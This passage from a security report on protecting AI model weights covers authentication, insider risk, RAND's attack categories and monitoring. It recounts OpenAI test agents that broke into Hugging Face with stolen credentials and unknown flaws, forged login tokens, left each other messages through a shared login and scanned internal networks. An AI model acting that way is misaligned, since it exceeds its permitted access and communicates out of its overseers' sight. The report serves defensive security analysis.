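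Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes further campaigns in July. The group posed as Lynne Parker, formerly a senior technology official at the White House, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, an economist formerly at the State Department. It invited experts to join a fictitious AI policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. In later messages, it sent malware or tried to get the experts' passwords. Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026) reports that the group wanted access to Microsoft 365 accounts.

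Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, its servers and its choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied US hacking allegations.

The group targeted fewer than ten people, who worked on AI policy at organisations such as think tanks and universities. Proofpoint concluded that the group wanted to learn how the US makes policy, not to steal technology, so the campaign is not evidence that anyone tried to steal model weights. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported an earlier case closer to a developer, in which a Chinese-speaking group emailed malware to fewer than ten people connected to one leading US AI organisation.

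Passkeys would have protected the experts' accounts from password theft if the accounts accepted no weaker login, but they would not have stopped the malware. An attacker could also use the experts' mailboxes to reach AI companies, because an email from a policy expert's real account is more convincing than one from an impostor's.

### What Anthropic has put in place

When Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, a detailed account of its defences against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard, distinct from RAND's SL3.

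An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also uses hardware keys for multi-factor authentication more generally, along with single sign-on and session timeouts. Its staff devices run only approved programs, which should block many of the infostealers that employees might download by accident.

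Anthropic says it has more than 100 security controls and that many follow established practice elsewhere. It considers one unusual, a limit on data leaving the systems that hold the weights, which was still preliminary in 2025.

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 standard to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the untargeted campaigns of state-sponsored hackers. The standard does not cover about ten other groups with state-level resources, or states that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

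ASL-3 therefore doesn't cover theft by a researcher who can legitimately request access, although the second approver still makes such theft harder. RAND's SL3 aims to stop employees who have real access, so ASL-3 is the weaker standard against insiders, despite the similar name.

Anthropic also said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but did not say how many there were. That number would be more informative than the number of controls, because a thief needs only one exception that leads to the weights.

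### From promises to controls

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned measures, including requiring a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval for access to the weights. In May 2025, it reported that all three requirements were working. Anthropic had also planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, but the 2025 report does not list these tools among the finished measures.

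Anthropic has since weakened its larger promises. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy set out the protections that models would need as they became more capable. The company had committed to pausing development if it could not put these protections in place in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. The version in force since July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but cannot guarantee that they will hold against attackers who keep adapting. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends industry-wide security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, but does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level on its own.

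Anthropic also publishes a security roadmap, which the policy describes as a set of public goals rather than "hard commitments". By July 2027, it aims to complete a strong majority of the improvements on an internal list. In May 2026, it moved the deadline for part of its long-term security research from May to September so that staff could work on those improvements first. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, so for now it will probably have to rely on restricted tools and output limits, RAND's other two options at SL3.

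### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI's AccessManager, like Anthropic's system, requires approval from other people and grants only temporary access to the weights. The FIDO Alliance reports that OpenAI also protects its staff and infrastructure with YubiKeys, a brand of security key. Yubico, the manufacturer, makes a similar claim in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, where it tells customers that they can copy the security OpenAI uses internally.

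Yubico has a commercial interest in saying so. Neither account shows whether OpenAI requires every employee to use a key or has disabled weaker methods.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published frameworks in 2025 that set security goals for their models. These frameworks give less detail than Anthropic's report on how employees log in and who must approve access. Leading Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download. For those models, strong logins can prevent tampering with the files, but they can prevent theft only before release.

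### OpenAI's hardware passkey rule for customers

OpenAI has published much more about how some of its customers must log in. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers more capable and less restricted models for defensive work. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey. Those without one get only standard model access in ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

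The rule builds on an account setting that OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced in April. The setting disables password login and account recovery by email or text message. Users can recover an account only with a backup passkey, another security key or a recovery key, and OpenAI's support staff cannot help them. An attacker therefore cannot take over an account by calling support, but a user who loses every recovery method loses the account.

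Members had to turn on the setting by 1 June, when a software passkey was still enough. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on used phishing-resistant authentication. This saves large companies from managing a separate set of keys, but OpenAI has to rely on their statements being accurate.

The rule guards against unauthorised use of a model, not theft of its weights. Such use is still a concern, as the reported access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials showed. A hardware key makes an account harder to steal or resell because logging in requires the physical key, but a member can still log in and let someone else use the session.

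Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out a problem with requiring passkeys for programs that use the models automatically. Such a program couldn't run unattended if every request required a touch of the key, but if one login covers many requests, a thief who steals the resulting session doesn't need the key.

Any service that issues a reusable token after login is vulnerable to session theft, although Forrester, a research firm, calls the risk unique to OpenAI's case. OpenAI's setting reduces the risk by shortening sessions, alerting users to new logins and letting them review active sessions. OpenAI says the setting covers logins to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so it probably doesn't require a touch for every automated request. Programs that use stored API keys need a different defence, such as binding each key to one machine.

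Forrester also objects that lost keys are costly to replace, that people with limited dexterity or vision find them difficult to use, and that they are unavailable in some countries. On the day the rule took effect, Yubico (2026) began selling its discounted pair of keys to OpenAI users in ten more countries, which partly addresses the last objection. Forrester suggests securely synchronised software passkeys as a more convenient alternative. For a small group with access to unusually dangerous capabilities, hardware keys seem worth the inconvenience, because a synchronised passkey is only as safe as the cloud account that stores it.

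### What outside evidence can establish

An OpenAI customer can test the new login rule by turning on the setting and trying to log in with a password. Outsiders cannot run the same test on the systems that hold the weights, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Security certificates | An auditor examined the company's controls or how it manages security | Whether the controls cover every route to the weights |
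| Simulated attacks by outside experts | Whether those experts could get in | Routes they did not try, and often the results |
| Yearly outside review of Anthropic's policy | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Whether the protections work |
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | Whether experts who see the confidential details find the reasoning sound | Systems the reviewers did not test themselves |
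| Incident disclosures | That a particular defence failed | Break-ins that the company missed or kept private |

Anthropic holds several certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security. These certificates are useful evidence that a company has a functioning security programme, but they apply to all kinds of businesses, and a company can earn them without meeting RAND's benchmarks for protecting model weights.

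Auditors also often test only a sample of accounts. If 10 of a company's 1,000 accounts lack the required login protection and an auditor checks 25 at random, the auditor has about a 78% chance of missing all 10. An auditor should therefore check every account that can reach the weights, which is practical because there should be few.

Outside experts have already improved Anthropic's defences. The company says audits of its initial ASL-3 design produced important suggestions, but the public does not know what was wrong or whether every problem is fixed. Companies have good reason to withhold such details because a list of weaknesses would help attackers.

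The same tension affects Anthropic's risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section of less than a page on weight security in its appendix on monitoring internal use of models. The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. It also requires one when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the policy, asks for it, and that review may be private. Reviewers see almost everything in the sections they examine and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. In a public review, they can publish their criticism.

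Employees are another check. Anthropic shares the full risk reports with at least 200 of them, accepts anonymous reports of violations and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Under its policy, Anthropic must tell its board if it confirms a violation that poses a serious safety risk, but the policy says only that it "may" tell the public.

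Developers could publish more without giving attackers much help, including how many people can read the weights, how many exceptions to the login rules remain, and whether an independent tester managed to log in with a phishable method. A falling number of exceptions would be more convincing than another list of controls.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own security policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, focused on the cloud companies whose computers run Claude:

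1. ASL-3 promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Anthropic's weights are on machines in many ordinary data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its own espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

Habryka inferred the second point from the regions where Claude was available. He had no inside evidence of how the machines were protected. He did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year.

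Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said a policy change made on 14 May 2025 put the scenario out of scope. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change excluded all sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft.

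Habryka answered that "insiders" normally means a company's own staff. By his estimate, including people at the cloud companies would expand the excluded group from 50–100 people to as many as 3,000. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. He later said he took the standard to cover partners' staff who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them.

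Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed to prevent Amazon's staff from reading customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic's own research paper on the subject called for measures that most data centres did not yet have.

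Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording. The standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers and defines the types of insider in a footnote to that phrase, so few readers would expect the exclusion to include a cloud company's executives. Anthropic also invited suspicion by narrowing the standard in the same month it began applying it.

The public evidence does not show whether the weights were actually exposed. Clinton knew how the partners protected the machines but could not describe it, and Habryka had no way to test the plausible attack he described. An independent reviewer could inspect the partners' systems in confidence and publish only whether the partners' staff can extract the weights.

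## What phishing-resistant authentication cannot stop

The espionage team in Habryka's scenario would take the weights from the machines that hold them, without going through a login page. Many other attacks on the weights also avoid the login or begin after it. RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems.

The categories and numbers in the table come from RAND, except for the last two columns, which are a separate analysis. That analysis assumes that every employee account accepts only phishing-resistant login, including during account recovery.

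| Category | Methods | Effect of strong login | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | None | A software flaw can let an attacker in without a login |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Largely blocks two, slows two | Phishing and password guessing fail, but a program's stolen key still works |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | None | The attacker forges or skips the proof of identity |
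| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Blocks one | Weaker logins are gone, but open storage and stray copies remain |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Slows two | Hijacking customer accounts to question a model is harder |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Slows one | An overheard password is useless |
| Physical access | 7 | Slows one | A stolen laptop is harder to use, but a server is not |
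| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Slows one | Suppliers' staff must log in, but their software need not |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | None | The employee can log in |

On this analysis, strong login largely blocks only three of the 38 methods: tricking people out of their credentials, guessing passwords, and using a weaker alternative login. The count understates its value, because attackers use some methods far more than others. RAND cites Google Cloud figures that attribute nearly half of security incidents on customers' accounts to weak passwords. But RAND warns that extra protection in one category does not compensate for a gap in another.

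### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into it while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models were working as agents, able to use software tools and take many steps without human direction. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and tried to get them. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws.

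The agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, according to the technical report OpenAI published later, so they did not need to phish anyone. They used those credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of the company's production servers. There they collected more credentials, including some for its private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging system. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

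Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with its public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. Its automated monitoring detected the intrusion, and it recorded more than 17,000 events by the attacker. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts as early as May. OpenAI confirms agents used exposed credentials that month, but says it has no evidence of a link to the July intrusion.

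Security keys for Hugging Face's staff would not have kept the agents out. The flaws did not require an employee's login, and the stolen credentials were of the kind that programs present without one. Judging by the two companies' accounts, other identity controls could have limited the spread:

- **Narrower permissions.** A credential from one server opened a secret belonging to the tool that managed access to the clusters. Another agent stole a temporary credential that covered only one machine, and the system refused its requests for anything more.
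- **Device checks.** The agents used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network. A rule that each machine must prove possession of a key in company hardware would probably have blocked this.
- **Protected signing keys.** The agents forged a login token with stolen signing material, as Storm-0558 had done at Microsoft. Keeping the key in a hardware module would have made it much harder to steal.

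None of these would have fixed the flaws. They would have made each compromised server less useful for reaching the next.

### AI agents with valid credentials

The agents also misused credentials that OpenAI had given them. Many of the company's research jobs shared one login for an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI found that agents had used this login to leave each other messages on the service, without having to exploit a flaw. The service correctly identified the account each time, but a login proves only which account is acting, not that anyone wants the action.

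A shared login makes this problem worse because the log shows the same account name for every job. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs in early July. A developer should give each agent its own identity, with permissions that cover one task and expire when it ends. Investigators can then trace an action to a particular agent, and staff can shut that agent out without stopping the others.

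Even narrow permissions can be misused. An agent allowed to upload files can upload a message, and one allowed to read the weights can try to copy them. Some checks therefore need to apply to the action itself. OpenAI recommends that customers of its coding tool use a second model to review actions that need extra permissions. The reviewing model can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the tested runs from the Hugging Face incident.

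OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results come from tests on an incident the company already understood, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to the hacking test and said there was no need to stop it.

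Developers increasingly use agents for AI research, so some agents will need to run experiments on valuable models. The restricted interfaces that RAND recommends for human researchers would let agents do much of this work without being able to read the weights.

### Insiders and coercion

A dishonest employee can do more damage than an agent with the same permissions, because the employee also knows the building, colleagues and security rules. According to RAND, an intelligence service can recruit even employees who are unwilling to help a foreign government, because its recruiter can pretend to work for anyone and fit the story to the employee's beliefs. For example, the recruiter might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly that a leak would slow it down.

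States can also place agents in a company. RAND points out that many organisations choose candidates by similar criteria, so a state can train an agent for such jobs long before it picks a target. Once hired, the agent receives a genuine account and security key.

Under an insider programme, the company addresses this risk by monitoring how employees use the weights, telling them about the monitoring, and giving colleagues a way to report concerns. At SL4, RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. Joint approval is a further check.

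A security key cannot stop an attacker who threatens an honest employee into helping, because the employee can touch the key and enter the PIN. RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten them. Attackers can also persuade an employee to break a small rule, then threaten to report it.

Joint approval makes coercion harder because the attacker has to control at least two people. A company can also weaken blackmail over small mistakes by letting staff admit them without losing their jobs. At SL5, RAND calls for personal protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material.

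### Malware, software flaws and suppliers

Malware on an employee's laptop can steal a session or act through one that is already open. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password manager company. Attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. They captured the employee's password by recording keystrokes, then used it to reach sensitive company data. If LastPass had required a security key, the password alone would not have been enough, but the malware could still have waited for the employee to log in and then used the session.

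SL4 limits this risk with an application allowlist, which stops a device from running any program the company has not approved. Restricted interfaces limit the damage if malware gets through, because malware using an employee's access cannot read the weights if the employee cannot.

A flaw in a server's software may let an attacker in without involving an employee. Companies can fix known flaws by updating promptly, and in its SL2 benchmark RAND suggests installing security updates on production systems within 21 days. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, so no update exists. RAND found prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. The cheapest would use up an SL2 attacker's whole budget, while SL3 attackers could afford several. RAND also cites an earlier study of its own, in which a typical zero-day stayed secret for five years after an exploit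 developer found it.

Confidential computing can protect the weights even on a server that an intruder partly controls. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory, and the key system releases the decryption key only after the hardware proves which software it is running. The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights, although RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. Confidential computing does not help if the approved program that handles the decrypted weights has a flaw.

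An attacker can also plant malicious code in software that the developer installs. RAND describes an attack on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Someone replaced one component of its pre-release version with a malicious package that collected sensitive data from users' systems. Code like this runs with the permissions of whatever program loads it, so the attacker doesn't have to log in.

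Developers can keep an inventory of their software and require a signed record of how each package was built. The record lets them reject a package that did not come from the expected source code and build system. It does not reveal malicious code that a trusted contributor has added to the source, so the most sensitive systems should use as little outside code as possible.

### Misconfigured storage and untracked copies

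Phishing-resistant authentication cannot protect a service that doesn't require users to log in. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents also used a service that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, Modal's chief technology officer said that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

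RAND cites a 2023 incident in which AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords, keys and backups of employees' computers. They had shared an access token that covered far more storage than intended. Anyone with the token could read the data without logging in, so stronger login security for employees would not have protected it.

A forgotten copy of the weights is dangerous for a similar reason. Training produces many checkpoints, and researchers may make temporary copies that they never delete. OpenAI missed a copy even when it was looking for them. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research models involved in the intrusion, but it says staff later found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

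The remedy is to store weights in a few central places and regularly search the network for copies elsewhere. RAND calls for these searches at SL2, unless the company can prevent unauthorised copies altogether. Central storage also makes other controls more useful, because a limit on outgoing data protects only the systems behind it.

### Physical access and permitted queries

Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to bypass its login. RAND found a USB cable on sale for $180 that contains a hidden chip and can give an attacker remote control of a computer. An amateur could easily afford one. More capable attackers can freeze a server's memory chips, which preserves the encryption keys in them long enough to read.

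At SL3, anyone walking from a public area to the servers must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards often check for intruders, and staff search the premises for unauthorised devices about once a month. Confidential computing adds some protection if an intruder reaches a server, but Habryka's objection about teams with unlimited physical access still applies.

A customer can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the customer asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The resulting imitation may be good enough for their purpose. Strong login proves that the customer owns the account, but it doesn't restrict what they do with the answers.

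Model extraction is an attempt to recover a model's weights from its answers. RAND reports that researchers obtained one part of several OpenAI models this way with ordinary customer access. Experts' opinions on recovering a whole model ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

SL3 limits how many queries each credential can make, which slows both methods. An attacker can open more accounts to get around the limit, so the developer also has to look for many accounts asking related questions. Tighter limits would protect the model better but would also affect customers who legitimately need many answers.

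### How a cap on outgoing data buys time

Most of these routes end with a thief moving a very large file out of the developer's network. A cap on outgoing data can therefore help even when the developer did not foresee how the thief would get in.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the time needed to copy them is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second.

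The table's last column covers the case where the thief first shrinks the model to a quarter of its size by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

| Maximum outgoing speed | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Reduced copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
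| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Whether a cap is low enough depends on how quickly the developer notices an intruder. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the company began to contain them on 20 July. In 12 days, a thief limited to 10 megabits per second could copy 1.3 terabytes, more than enough for the reduced model. At 1 megabit per second, the thief could copy 130 gigabytes, about a quarter of the reduced model.

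A strict bandwidth cap is easier to tolerate on servers that only answer questions in text. At about 4 bytes per token, 1 megabit per second is enough for roughly 31,000 tokens per second, before allowing for encryption and formatting. Researchers who move large files between sites would find the same cap much harder to work with.

Like the quotas for researchers, the cap on each server needs to be combined with a limit on the total. If 100 servers can each send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls them all can send 100 megabits per second and finish the full copy in 44 hours instead of 185 days. The thief must also be unable to change the cap. At SL4, RAND requires hardware to enforce it, because an intruder with administrator rights could rewrite a software setting. Since the intrusion, OpenAI has been adding firewalls that its research jobs should not be able to alter, and alerts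 for unusual volumes of traffic.

A bandwidth cap does little to protect small secrets. One of the files the agents took was a 16-megabyte archive of private test data, which would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second limit in about two minutes. A password or decryption key would take a fraction of a second, so the developer still needs other controls to keep a thief from using a stolen key on a copy of the weights outside the capped network.

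### Why capable states call for more

RAND judged that eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. States can also use the more ordinary methods on a larger scale. A criminal group may have one or two zero-days, whereas a leading state may have dozens. RAND cites a Chinese law under which the government learns of newly discovered flaws before the companies that need to fix them.

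A state may also be able to obtain a fraudulent certificate that defeats FIDO2's domain check. In 2011, an intruder at the certificate authority DigiNotar issued fraudulent certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of people in Iran.

RAND therefore requires independent layers of security around the weights: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of defeating all of them is 1% with two layers and 0.01% with four. If all four run on software with the same flaw, the chance may still be 10%. This is one reason SL4 puts critical protections in hardware and SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers.

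These requirements would slow research and cost far more than security keys. Public evidence is not enough to tell whether some of RAND's experts were right that SL3 would be enough, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Some SL4 measures take years to build, so a developer that waits for a known theft of weights by a state before starting on SL4 may start too late.

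AI agents may also make RAND's lower security levels less adequate than they were when RAND defined them in 2024. OpenAI's models found and exploited several unknown flaws within weeks, which under RAND's scheme would be expected of a well-funded team. OpenAI considers attacks by groups of agents a credible near-term threat to companies in general. Criminals would need a similarly capable model without effective safeguards, and the main model in the intrusion was never intended for release. If criminals do get such a model, those with an SL2 budget could use methods that SL2 was not meant to stop.
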